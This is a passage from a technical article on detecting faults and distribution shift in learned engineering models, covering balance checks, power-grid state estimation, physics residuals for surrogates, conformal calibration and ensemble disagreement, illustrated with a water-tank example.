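| Closed outlet | 200 litres | 0 | 200 litres | 0 |
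| Outflow meter reads 3% high | 200 litres | 206 litres | 0 | 6 litres |
| Unmetered inflow of 0.0005 | 200 litres | 200 litres | 5 litres | 5 litres |

The meter drift shifts the balance by 4.2 standard deviations, so a limit at three standard deviations detects it at the first sample 89% of the time. The clog doesn't change the balance, because the water it holds back raises the level in the tank. The check therefore distinguishes a faulty outflow meter from a changed outlet. It also distinguishes the clog from the leak, usually within one or two samples. It cannot distinguish the leak from an inflow meter that reads 2.5% too low, because both affect the balance and the predictions in exactly the same way.

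Adding up the unexplained volume over a longer period reveals smaller drifts. A drift of 0.5% adds 1 litre per sample, but after 60 samples the total is 60 litres, with a standard deviation of 11. Random errors in the level matter little over such a period, because only the first and last readings enter the total. Constant errors matter more. A new meter may already be off by a few tenths of a percent, and some water evaporates, so the total drifts even when nothing has changed. Engineers have to measure this normal imbalance first and then look for departures from it.

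A large plant has many balances. Let the vector z hold all the measurements, with error covariance R, and let each row of a matrix A describe one balance. Then

r = Az, with covariance V = ARAᵀ, and the test statistic is rᵀV⁻¹r.

If the balances hold and the errors are Gaussian, the statistic has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. The tank has one balance, so the 1% threshold is 6.6. An imbalance of 6 litres gives 6²/1.41² = 18, far above that threshold.

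Comparing several balances can often show which meter is wrong, which a single balance can't do. If a meter between two tanks reads too high, water seems to vanish on one side of it and appear on the other. Many plants run reconciliation software, which adjusts the measurements until they balance. The adjusted values still balance when a meter has failed, so the monitor has to use the raw readings.

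### Bad data in power grids

Power-grid operators have an established version of this test. They need the voltage at every bus, a point where lines, generators and loads meet, but their measurements are noisy and some may be wrong. State estimation finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements. The laws of electric circuits, which include conservation of charge, determine what each meter should read for any set of voltages.

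*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) gives the standard form. Let h(x) be the readings that the circuit equations predict for voltages x. The estimator chooses x to minimize

J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i. With m measurements and n unknowns, the minimum of J has approximately a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The test flags the data as bad if J exceeds the quantile for the chosen false-alarm rate.

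Each bus has a voltage magnitude and an angle, and one angle serves as the reference, so a grid with 14 buses has 27 unknowns. With 41 measurements, J has 14 degrees of freedom, so it averages 14 and exceeds 29.1 in 1% of normal cases. With only 27 measurements, the estimator could generally fit any readings exactly, so the test couldn't detect wrong ones.

The usual next step is to look for the faulty meter. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which describes open-source software for state estimation, explains the largest normalized residual test. The software divides each measurement's residual by that residual's standard deviation, finds the largest result, and removes the corresponding measurement if the result exceeds a threshold. The test needs more redundancy than the tank provides. The tank has three measured quantities (inflow, outflow and the change in level) and two unknown flows, which leaves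 one degree of freedom. All three normalized residuals therefore have the same size, and the test cannot single out a meter.

A residual check cannot detect errors that are consistent with its equations. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) shows for a linear grid model that such errors leave the residual unchanged. On the tank, this would happen if both flow meters drifted upward by the same amount.

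A grid alarm is also harder to interpret than a tank alarm. The water balance contains nothing about the outlet, so changing the outlet cannot disturb the balance. The circuit equations include the properties of every line and which lines are connected. If someone disconnects a line and the software still counts it as connected, J can rise even if every meter is working correctly.

These tests can also protect a learned model from bad inputs. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) tested a neural network that estimates the state of a simulated 118-bus grid. The network's errors grew considerably when 10% to 50% of its inputs were corrupted, but stayed low when a statistical test found and corrected the bad inputs before they reached the network.

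### Checking a surrogate against its equations

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a computationally intensive physical simulation. Many surrogates predict a whole field, such as the air velocity at every point around a wing, and the true field obeys known differential equations. The equation residual is the amount by which the predicted field fails to satisfy those equations. Software can compute it without measurements or a simulation.

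For air at low speed, one of the equations expresses conservation of mass. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical velocities, it is

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0.

The software estimates each derivative from neighbouring grid points. If the points are 1 cm apart and u increases from 10.0 to 10.2 m/s between a point's left and right neighbours, the derivative of u is 0.2/0.02 = 10 per second. For the equation to hold, v has to decrease by 0.2 m/s between the lower and upper neighbours. If the surrogate predicts a decrease of only 0.1 m/s, the residual is 5 per second, as if air were being created at that point.

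The check is worthwhile because the calculation takes far less time than solving the equations. It would add little for the tank, where a simple formula gives the outflow directly: 0.0236 cubic metres per second at 1.39 m. If a network predicted 0.022, the residual would be 0.0016, but anyone who trusted the formula enough to check the network against it could use the formula instead.

An equation residual can detect when a surrogate has departed from the assumed physics, but not when the plant has. After the partial clog, for example, the networks still agree with the formula at 1.05 m because both describe the clean outlet.

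Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, turned equation residuals into a trust score for surrogates that predict the airflow around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. Their surrogates predict the two velocities, the pressure p (divided by density) and the extra viscosity that represents turbulence. Besides conservation of mass, the software checks conservation of momentum in both directions. For the horizontal direction, the residual is

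u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − ν∇²u,

where ν is the total viscosity and ∇²u is the sum of the second derivatives of u. The software squares the residuals, adds a term for violations at the airfoil's surface and the outer edge, and takes the square root. It scales the result to between 0 and 1 and combines it with a similarly scaled measure of the model's own uncertainty. The trust score is

1 − (0.6 × residual + 0.4 × uncertainty).

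A region is green if the score is above 0.85, red if it is below 0.55 and yellow in between. The weights and colour limits are design choices, so a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right.

### How well the residual ranks errors

The data came from AirfRANS, a collection of about 1,000 airflow simulations. The main experiment used 800 cases for training and 200 for testing. Jabbary and Ghanavati trained each version of a grid-based network with three random seeds and calculated the rank correlation between a case's mean residual and its true error. A value of 1 means ranking the cases by residual gives the same order as ranking them by true error, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

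One version added a corrector, a second network that learns from the true fields how to adjust the first network's output. Two further experiments drew their test cases from ranges missing from the training data, one for angle of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing) and the other for Reynolds number, which rises with airspeed.

| Test cases | Plain network | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
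| Same range as training | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Unseen Reynolds numbers | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Unseen angles of attack | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Jabbary and Ghanavati conclude that the plain network's signal collapses at unseen angles and that the corrected network's signal stays reliable. The first claim is too strong, since the plain network's correlation was only 0.40 to begin with. Its correlation was much higher at unseen Reynolds numbers. The results fit a simpler reading, that the residual's usefulness depends on the network and the kind of shift, not just on the governing equations. Engineers would have to test the ranking on the shifts they expect, using cases with known answers.

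Better accuracy also does not explain why the corrector more than doubled the correlation at unseen angles. The corrector changed the output only modestly, reducing the error in horizontal velocity by 18% and in pressure by 24% but increasing the error in vertical velocity by 7%. The team did not repeat the angle test with its strongest network, a published design named Transolver, whose correlation on familiar cases was 0.61 over five seeds.

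A rank correlation also compares cases within one test set, so it doesn't show whether residuals rise when conditions become unfamiliar, which is what a monitor has to detect. A little evidence suggests that they do. When the team tested the airfoil-trained Transolver on a cylinder, a shape absent from its training data, the residual far from the body was about seven times as high as for airfoils, after adjusting for airspeed. But the test covered only one new shape, and the prediction was visibly wrong even without checking the residual.

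On familiar airfoils, the residual helped identify which predictions to reject. Rejecting the 10% of cases with the highest residuals achieved about 67% of the reduction in mean error that perfect knowledge of the errors would allow. Adding the disagreement among five networks raised this to 91%, but running them took about 10 s per case. The residual check took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3.8 s for the prediction itself and around 25 minutes on 16 processor cores for the original simulation. Within a single field, high residuals were a poor indicator of which points were wrong.

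### Calibrating equation residuals

A residual of 5 per second is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal. Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, use conformal prediction to set an upper limit for normal residuals, with the residual as the nonconformity score. They run the surrogate from many starting conditions, compute the residuals of its predictions and take the 90% quantile as the limit. For a new prediction from the same range of conditions, the residual stays below that limit at least 90% of the time.

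The method needs no true solutions, because an exact solution has a residual of zero. It therefore suits problems where each simulation takes a lot of computation, and Gopakumar and colleagues applied it to surrogate models of plasma in fusion reactors. One version covers a whole simulated field at once, so the software can accept or reject an entire prediction and pass rejected cases to a conventional solver.

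The guarantee covers residuals, not prediction errors. A surrogate that predicts poorly everywhere has large calibration residuals, which set a high limit, so 90% of its poor predictions still pass. Gopakumar and colleagues state that it is difficult to convert their bounds into bounds on the physical quantities. The method also assumes that calibration and live starting conditions are exchangeable. This assumption is useful for shift detection because a rejection rate well above 10% suggests that the live cases differ from the calibration ones.

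Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, keeps the interval around the predicted value but widens it where the residual is large. For a prediction f with residual R, the interval is

f ± q(1 + λ|R|),

where λ sets the influence of the physics and q comes from calibration cases with known answers. With λ = 1, a point with a residual of 1 gets an interval twice as wide as a point with a residual of zero.

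Coverage was 89% to 91% across six simulated problems in heat, structures and fluids. Ordinary conformal intervals did equally well on the problems where Chin compared them, as the theory predicts, so coverage is no reason to include the residual. Including it could still make intervals wider where errors are larger, but only if residual and error are positively correlated. For a loaded beam they were practically uncorrelated, and the widths hardly varied. For a heat problem the correlation was negative, so the method widened the intervals where errors tended to be smaller. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this dependence by using only output errors on cases with known answers.

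Chin also tested what happens when one surrogate supplies the input to another. A thermal model predicted a temperature field, and a structural model used it to predict how a part would deform. Coverage of the structural intervals was 84.9% with true temperatures but 26.7% with predicted ones. An earlier test, which imitated the upstream errors with random noise of the same size, had suggested a loss of only 5.7 percentage points. Unlike random noise, real prediction errors cluster in space. The thermal model had caused a shift in the structural model's inputs, so engineers need to calibrate chained surrogates while they are connected.

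### Small residuals with large errors

A prediction can satisfy the equations and still be wrong, for example because it uses the wrong initial or boundary conditions. Suppose a surrogate predicts the tank's level over the next hour but starts from 1.2 m when the true level is 1.0 m. Its curve can obey the outflow equation exactly, with a residual of zero. The error shrinks on its own, to roughly 2 cm after four minutes. If a pump removed water at a fixed rate instead, the error would stay at 20 cm and the residual would still be zero. The test should therefore also check initial and boundary conditions.

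The choice of points where the residual is checked can also hide an error. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the equation −u″ = π² sin(πx) between 0 and 1, where u is zero at both ends. The solution is sin(πx). Adding sin(mπx), for a whole number m of at least 2, produces an error as large as the solution. The residual is m²π² sin(mπx), which is zero at x = 1/m, 2/m and so on, so a check at only those points would miss the error. Random points would expose it, but they would not expose the error in a second example, where the problem barely responds to one component of the solution. There the relative residual is below one part in a billion everywhere, but the error is still 100%.

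To turn a residual into a bound on the error, engineers need to know how strongly the equations can amplify it. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, do this for several equations. For the Poisson equation, −u″ = a, on an interval of length L,

largest error ≤ (L²/8) × largest residual + largest error at the ends.

Their surrogate had a largest residual of 0.11 on an interval of length 1. The error bound was 0.016 and the true error was 0.003, so the bound was useful. For the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves and was close to resonance in their test, the same approach gave a bound of 18 when the true error was 0.0007. A valid bound can therefore be too loose to be useful. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) likewise argues that controlling the residual is not enough without further conditions on the solution.

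A large residual can still be informative. Hsiang and colleagues repeatedly fed a surrogate's output back into it to simulate a chaotic system. The residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then jumped to about 100,000 between the ninth and eleventh, when sharp artificial features appeared. The predicted values still looked moderate in size, so a simple range check could have missed the failure.

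### Training on the equations

Many surrogates learn by minimizing both the equation residual and the error on known solutions. This can make the residual weaker evidence of error, because training may reduce the residual without reducing the error. When Jabbary and Ghanavati removed the residual from the training of their plain network, the residual's correlation with the true error on familiar cases rose from 0.40 to 0.61. The errors in velocity and pressure throughout the field also fell, but the error in pressure on the airfoil's surface doubled.

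Smoothing a predicted flow can lower its residual without making it more accurate. A uniform flow has a residual of zero because all its derivatives are zero, but it describes air with no wing in it. In one test, a trained network's predictions were too smooth, and in 160 of 200 cases they had a lower residual than the true field.

The corrector showed the reverse pattern. Over its first three steps on one trained network, the average residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54 while the squared error in horizontal velocity fell from 3.9 to 2.3. Choosing by residual between the original and corrected predictions would have meant picking the worse ones. The residual still ranked the cases better after correction than before. The residual can help engineers compare cases under one fixed model, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is better. Engineers have to set the alarm threshold again after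 any refit.

### Residuals when nothing is wrong

The true fields in AirfRANS had nonzero residuals in all 200 test cases, with a mean of 0.19 on the scale where uniform flow scores zero. The software checked the fields on a 128-by-128 grid, which is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air next to the wing. It also left out a term for turbulence that varies from place to place, and a finer grid would not correct that omission.

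An alarm threshold near zero would reject correct predictions, so the threshold has to be based on residuals from normal operation. Errors that change the residual by less than this background level are hard to detect. Some errors can't be detected at any size. For example, the momentum equation contains only pressure differences, so adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere leaves the residual unchanged.

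The residual may track error more closely when the physics is simpler. A second dataset covered smooth flow around blunt shapes, with no turbulence to approximate. There, the correlation between residual and error averaged 0.77 over three seeds, even though the largest shapes were missing from the training data. The network and the spread of errors also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physics.

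### Limits that no plant can exceed

Hard limits are the simplest physical check. They include ranges (a liquid level must lie between the container's floor and rim), signs (a density cannot be negative) and maximum rates of change. If a value breaks one of these limits, either the value or the limit is wrong, whereas an input outside the operational design domain may be real.

With an inflow of 0.020 cubic metres per second, the tank's level cannot rise by more than 0.2 m in 10 s, even with the outlet closed. If the reading jumps from 1.0 m to 1.3 m in that time, either a sensor is wrong or unmetered water is entering the tank. Closing the outlet makes the level rise by exactly 0.2 m, and a rate limit with a small margin for noise correctly accepts this accurate reading. The risk of overflow therefore needs a separate alarm.

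Physical limits also apply to a network's predictions. The clean outlet carries at most 0.0245 cubic metres per second, when the level is at the rim, so a network that predicts 0.026 is wrong. A network that predicts less outflow at a higher level is also wrong, and comparing its predictions at two levels reveals this error without any measurement.

One clear violation is enough for an alarm, and false alarms are rare if the margins allow for noise. But hard limits miss every error that stays plausible, including the partial clog and the meter drift. The check also has to run before any software that clips impossible values back into range, because clipping can hide a violation, for instance by changing a predicted level of 1.6 m to 1.5 m.

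Checking a predicted field against a physical limit only at grid points can miss violations between them. Hsiang and colleagues checked the space between points for one six-hour forecast from a weather surrogate with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that the predicted temperature was at most 47.24 °C everywhere in a rectangle around California; the highest value at the sampled points was 47.19 °C. The proof bounds the predicted temperature, not the actual temperature. It took 3.6 hours on one graphics processor, so the method is easier to use before deployment than during operation.

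## Ensemble disagreement: comparing several models with one another

Engineers often have no equation to check a prediction against and do not yet know the outcome. They can still train an ensemble of several models, called members, for the same task and compare their answers. If the members differ more than usual on some input, the training data probably did not determine the answer, and most of the members must be wrong.

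### How members come to differ

Networks with the same design, data and training would all give the same answers, so engineers have to vary something:

- **Starting weights.** Training starts from random values, and different starts lead to different networks that fit the data about equally well. Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell introduced in 2017, rely on this.
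- **Data samples.** In bootstrapping, each member trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement.
- **Architecture.** Members can differ in size or type.
- **Inputs.** Each member can receive a different subset of the sensor readings.
- **Stage of training.** A snapshot ensemble consists of copies of one network, saved at different points late in its training.

Members agree within the training range because the data constrain them there. If one of the tank's networks predicted a noticeably different outflow at 1.0 m, it would fit the data worse and training would correct it. Training does not correct such differences at 1.4 m, where each network's curve depends on its starting weights. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for using ensembles.

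However, members don't always disagree outside the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of learned engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble never compares an input with the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether its members react to unfamiliar ones. Five models based on decision trees would fail such a test on the tank, because each would predict a constant outflow of about 0.0219 cubic metres per second above 1.2 m. At 1.4 m they would still agree, but the true outflow is 0.0237.

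Bootstrapping can also produce models that are too similar. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of 100 networks that predict energies and forces in carbon crystals. Their bootstrap ensemble was often overconfident, probably because many training examples came from successive moments of the same simulation, so a resample that left some out still contained near-copies of them. For the tank, it would be better to resample whole days than single readings.

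### Splitting the total variance

Suppose each of M members states a mean μₘ and a noise variance sₘ² for its prediction, and let μ be the average of the means. The variance of the combined prediction is then

total variance = (1/M) Σ sₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)².

The first term is the average noise the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means, the usual measure of disagreement and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M when computing the second term, which makes it 25% larger for five members, so the alarm threshold has to use the same convention.

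The table gives plausible but invented predictions from the tank's five networks. An outflow error of 0.0001 cubic metres per second changes the predicted level by 1 mm over 10 s, so the last two columns are in millimetres. The spread is the square root of the disagreement term.

| Situation | Five predictions | True outflow | Spread | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 1.0 m | 0.01998 to 0.02002 | 0.0200 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
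| Inflow rise, about 1.4 m | 0.0219 to 0.0244 | 0.0237 | 8.6 mm | 5 mm |
| Partial clog, 1.05 m | 0.02047 to 0.02051 | 0.0200 | 0.1 mm | 5 mm |
| Closed outlet, 1.0 m | 0.01998 to 0.02002 | 0 | 0.1 mm | 200 mm |

If every network predicts a noise standard deviation of 5 mm, the total variance at 1.4 m is 25 + 73 = 98 square millimetres, which gives a standard deviation of 9.9 mm. The 90% interval widens from ±8.2 mm to ±16.3 mm, which is reasonable for an unfamiliar level.

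After the clog, the mean prediction is wrong by the same 5 mm, but the interval stays as narrow as before. All five networks learned from data recorded with a clean outlet, so they agree on an outdated prediction. When the outlet closes, they diverge only once the level has risen well past 1.2 m. At the 20 s sample, the level is 1.4 m and the overflow is 5 s away, whereas the residual is already large at 10 s.

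### Classifiers

A classifier outputs probabilities, so the corresponding measure uses entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Suppose two members each give 50% to "runway" and 50% to "no runway". The average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. If one member instead gives 99% to "runway" and the other gives 1%, the average is still 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. But each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so disagreement is 0.92 bits.

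Disagreement alone is a poor guide to which outputs are wrong. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated classifiers with 3 to 50 members whose predictions scattered more under some conditions than others. If reviewers inspected the 10% of cases with the highest scores, ranking by disagreement would catch 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than ranking by the entropy of the average prediction. Disagreement does not measure uncertainty that all members share, and it can be high even when the average prediction is confident and correct. A score that combined confidence and scatter improved on entropy by at most 3.7 points. The simulation used artificial Gaussian data, so the loss from ranking by disagreement may be larger or smaller with real classifiers.

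### Setting a threshold

As with distance scores, engineers can set the threshold at a high quantile of the spread on normal data. This data should be kept out of training, because members agree more closely on examples they have all trained on. Bootstrapped ensembles still need separate data, because each member leaves out about 37% of the samples but other members train on them.

Suppose the 99% quantile for the tank is 0.3 mm, and the spread first exceeds it at a level of 1.25 m. The tank reaches that level about 110 s after the inflow rises. A limit on the inflow reading triggers an alarm at the first sample, but it can't show where the networks' predictions start to diverge.

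With only five members, the spread is a rough estimate. Even if the members' predictions were independent and Gaussian, it would typically be off by about a third. A threshold close to the normal spread would therefore be unreliable, but an error of this size doesn't matter when the spread is 8.6 mm and the threshold is 0.3 mm.

A quantile from normal data shows what spread is unusual, but not how much error to expect at that spread. To estimate the error, engineers need outcomes from unusual conditions, such as a few supervised runs above 1.2 m. They then have to decide how many of those runs to keep for testing, because the runs would also improve the model if added to the training data.

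### Does disagreement track error?

In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Citing their work, Kirsch writes in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) that ensembles have outperformed more complex methods on many tasks. But Khan and Šiljak point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) that the standard tests corrupt images or move to a new city or season. These are covariate shifts, not concept shifts, and uncertainty estimates get worse even under covariate shift as the shift grows.

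Newer results show that disagreement can also fail when the inputs change. Kurniawan and colleagues stretched and compressed simulated crystals by up to 10% and compared their networks' energy predictions with a quantum-mechanical calculation. For graphene and graphite, the spread of predictions covered the true energy near the normal atomic spacing but often grew too slowly farther from it. For diamond, most true energies lay outside the spread. When diamond was stretched, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, and the networks still agreed. The training set contained diamond, but its atomic arrangements barely overlapped with those in the test. Varying the starting weights, the data, the active nodes or the stage of training across the networks did not prevent the problem.

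Khan and Šiljak studied changed dynamics, the closest match to the tank's clog. Their three networks predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Each network receives three camera frames, compressed by a fixed image encoder, and the robot's position, velocity and action. For each change to the physics, Khan and Šiljak compared 200 runs in which the change occurred partway through with the same runs left unchanged. The table shows how the error in the block's position, the one-step residual and the disagreement changed.

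| Change | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| Friction raised from 0 to 2 | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, first step | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, disagreement flagged only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Disagreement increased most, by 13%, when the lighting changed, which had no effect on the physics.

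The camera frames did contain evidence of the slippery floor, and a small classifier could partly detect it. But the networks barely used the block's past motion. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all motion, hardly changed the prediction error. In the training data, friction never varied and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so using its past motion would have done little to reduce the training error, whatever the networks' starting weights.

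The experiment covered only one task, and the three networks had only about 5% of the original model's training steps, so the alarm rates might differ with more training. But the fully trained original also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining doesn't explain the main result. Although disagreement missed the changed floor, it helped to identify difficult predictions in familiar conditions, where its rank correlation with the physical error one step ahead was 0.56.

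### Errors that members share

A simple identity shows what disagreement leaves out. For any outcome,

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of their predictions.

The average squared error of the tank's networks equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus their disagreement, measured as the variance of their predictions. At 1.4 m, the error of the mean contributes 22 mm² and disagreement contributes 73 mm², for a total of 95 mm². After the clog, the error of the mean contributes about 26 mm² and disagreement only 0.02 mm². Disagreement therefore sets no limit on the error of the mean. Adding more networks averages out their individual errors but leaves the error they share.

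With labelled data, engineers can estimate how often classifiers share errors. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts how often two ensemble members give the same wrong answer. In its example, five models classify three images, giving ten pairs per image and 30 comparisons in total. The two models give the same wrong answer in 12 comparisons, so the average wrong agreement is 0.4. In seven others, both are wrong but give different answers, so disagreement reveals only seven of the 19 comparisons in which both models are wrong.

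Different architectures or encoders can reduce errors that come from a shared design. They would not help with the clog, because even five very different models would all learn the old outflow from the old data.

### Less disagreement in larger models

Larger networks can agree more without being more accurate. Kirsch shows why with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Averaging many networks cancels most of their differences, so the averages converge as the inner ensembles grow. If each of the tank's five networks were replaced by the average of ten independently trained ones, the expected spread at 1.4 m would fall from 8.6 to 2.7 mm, but the error the networks share would remain.

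Kirsch suggests that wide networks may average internally in a similar way. As the networks in ensembles of ten image classifiers got wider, accuracy stayed about the same but disagreement fell, on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

This did not always make unfamiliar images harder to detect, because detection depends on the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved slightly with width for networks trained on handwritten digits, but got worse in a test with ensembles of ensembles on colour photographs. Engineers therefore cannot safely reuse a threshold from one set of networks for larger ones, and they also need to repeat the detection tests.

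### A boundary for planning

A wrong prediction can do more harm in a controller that plans with a learned model than in a monitor that only reports it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that optimization tends to find actions for which the model is wrong in a favourable direction. Suppose the tank's controller tries to store as much water as possible without overflow. At 1.4 m and an inflow of 0.0236, the network that predicts an outflow of 0.0244 forecasts a falling level, so a plan that relied on it alone would look safe. The network that predicts 0.0219 forecasts a rise of 17 mm per sample, and an overflow about a minute later if its prediction stays that low.

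Planners can use ensemble disagreement to avoid regions where the model's predictions are unreliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) stops a simulated sequence of actions when the ensemble becomes too uncertain. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also stops such sequences but does not count them as failures, because an unreliable prediction does not prove that the actions are dangerous.

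Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, make the boundary an explicit constraint. A safety filter changes a controller's command when the command could lead to an unsafe state. Their filter looks for the smallest change that keeps all predicted outcomes within the safety limits and within a "certain set", where the ensemble agrees well enough. The plan must also end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. For a single output, the measure of certainty is

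G = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance).

With the numbers above, G is 0.999 for the tank at 1.0 m and 0.25 at 1.4 m. Requiring G to be at least 0.8 would allow a spread of up to 2.5 mm. Because G is relative to noise, members that overestimate the noise would make the certain set too large.

In simulations of a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a drone, the filter led to fewer safety violations during learning than an earlier ensemble-based filter. The improvement was clearer for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. For these tests, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the method in ways that break its formal guarantees. The theory also assumes that the model has negligible bias inside the certain set. On the tank, the clog violates this assumption at 1.05 m, where G is still 0.999.

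Planning several steps ahead adds another difficulty, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) tested models that compress camera images and predict how the compressed state will change. They ran 50-step predictions for four simulated robots and measured disagreement among five networks. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the robot's predicted position grew. The predictions had drifted toward states common in training, where the networks agree, although the same actions would have taken the robot elsewhere. The models also predicted higher rewards than those actions earned in the simulator.

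In Khan and Šiljak's model, disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, but its correlation with the physical error fell from 0.56 to 0.22 within the first 15. Disagreement at the end of a long plan is therefore weak evidence of physical error in image-based models. It also can't detect changed dynamics, because a prediction made from one old image and a list of actions is the same whether or not the floor has since become slippery.

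### An ensemble that retrains itself

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble to repair a controller after a sensor fault. Each member receives a different random subset of the sensor readings, so when one sensor fails, the members that never used it can still work normally. The members are recurrent networks, which take earlier readings into account.

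Each member proposes an action and states a variance for it. The software starts with the first proposal and adds the others one at a time:

new consensus = old consensus + k × (member's action − old consensus), with k = consensus variance / (consensus variance + member's variance).

Suppose the consensus is 0 with a variance of 1, and a member with a faulty input outputs 1. If the member's reported variance is 9, k is 0.1 and the consensus moves only to 0.1. If its reported variance is 1, the consensus moves to 0.5.

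The robot acts on the consensus. Each member then trains toward that consensus at every time step, so no one has to supply the right answer. Members that output a high variance get a larger correction.

The ensemble members learned from 50 recorded runs of an expert controller. Lemmel and colleagues then tested them on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged runner called "halfcheetah".

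| Fault | Comparison | Result with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One joint reading of the ant shifts by 0.1 | Same ensemble without retraining; ensemble whose members see every sensor | Close to original performance if each member sees about 50% or 70% of the sensors; neither comparison recovers |
| One joint reading of the ant drops to zero | Same ensemble without retraining | Partial recovery |
| Noise in two halfcheetah readings slowly increases | Same ensemble without retraining | The robot travels farther before it collapses |

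The researchers report rewards and distances but no failure rates. The first test had only three random seeds per ensemble, too few to estimate how often a repair fails. Recovery took many of the 100 practice episodes, and at first the ant could not walk. A real machine would need a fallback controller until it recovered.

Sensor masking offers less protection when several sensors fail. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with an independent 50% chance of seeing any given sensor. If one sensor fails, there is a 3% chance that all five members are affected and a 50% chance that at least three are. If two fail, these figures rise to 24% and 90%. Lemmel and colleagues tested noise in two readings at once, but not a mix of different faults in several sensors.

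The consensus can remain sound when most members are corrupted, provided those members output high variances. But Schotschneider and colleagues warn that networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If most members are confidently wrong, the consensus becomes a wrong training target, and every update moves the uncorrupted members toward it. Disagreement then shrinks as the controller gets worse, so a monitor should use frozen copies of the original members.

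The order of the members also affects the result. With the published formulas, the last of five equally confident members gets half the total weight, and each of the first two gets one sixteenth. One confident but corrupted member in last place could therefore do more harm than two such members at the start. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge this effect but kept the order fixed.

The method also depends on some members still producing the right response. After the tank clogs, none of the five networks does, so training them toward their average would only make their predictions of the old outflow more similar. Correcting them requires refitting them to new measurements.

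### An ensemble of safety filters

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses five models to decide when to override a controller. Each model estimates how safe a state is and has its own policy for avoiding danger. A positive estimate means that the model's policy should be able to prevent a collision.

Because these estimates can be too optimistic, the researchers calibrate each model with conformal prediction. They sample 10,000 states, run the model's safety policy from each, and compare the estimated safety with the safety achieved. They then subtract a high quantile of the overestimates from every new estimate. At a nominal error rate of 6%, the correction ranged from 0.87 for the best model to 2.37 for the worst.

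The filter overrides the ordinary controller only if all five corrected estimates are zero or below. It then follows the policy of the model with the highest estimate. One version of the filter chooses a model again at every step, while the other keeps the same model until the ordinary controller is safe again according to that model.

Each controller had 50 trials in which a simulated car had to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming toward it. The ordinary controller ignored both vehicles. Hitting a vehicle or leaving the road counted as a violation.

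| Controller | Violations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 46% |
| Single filters, average of five | 8% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| Best single filter | 2% |
| Ensemble, new choice at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeps its choice | 6% |

Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched the best single model, but the ensemble had two violations and that model had one. With 50 trials, this difference means little, since two violations are compatible with a true rate as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Still, the results suggest that an ensemble can limit the damage from one bad member when engineers don't know in advance which member is bad.

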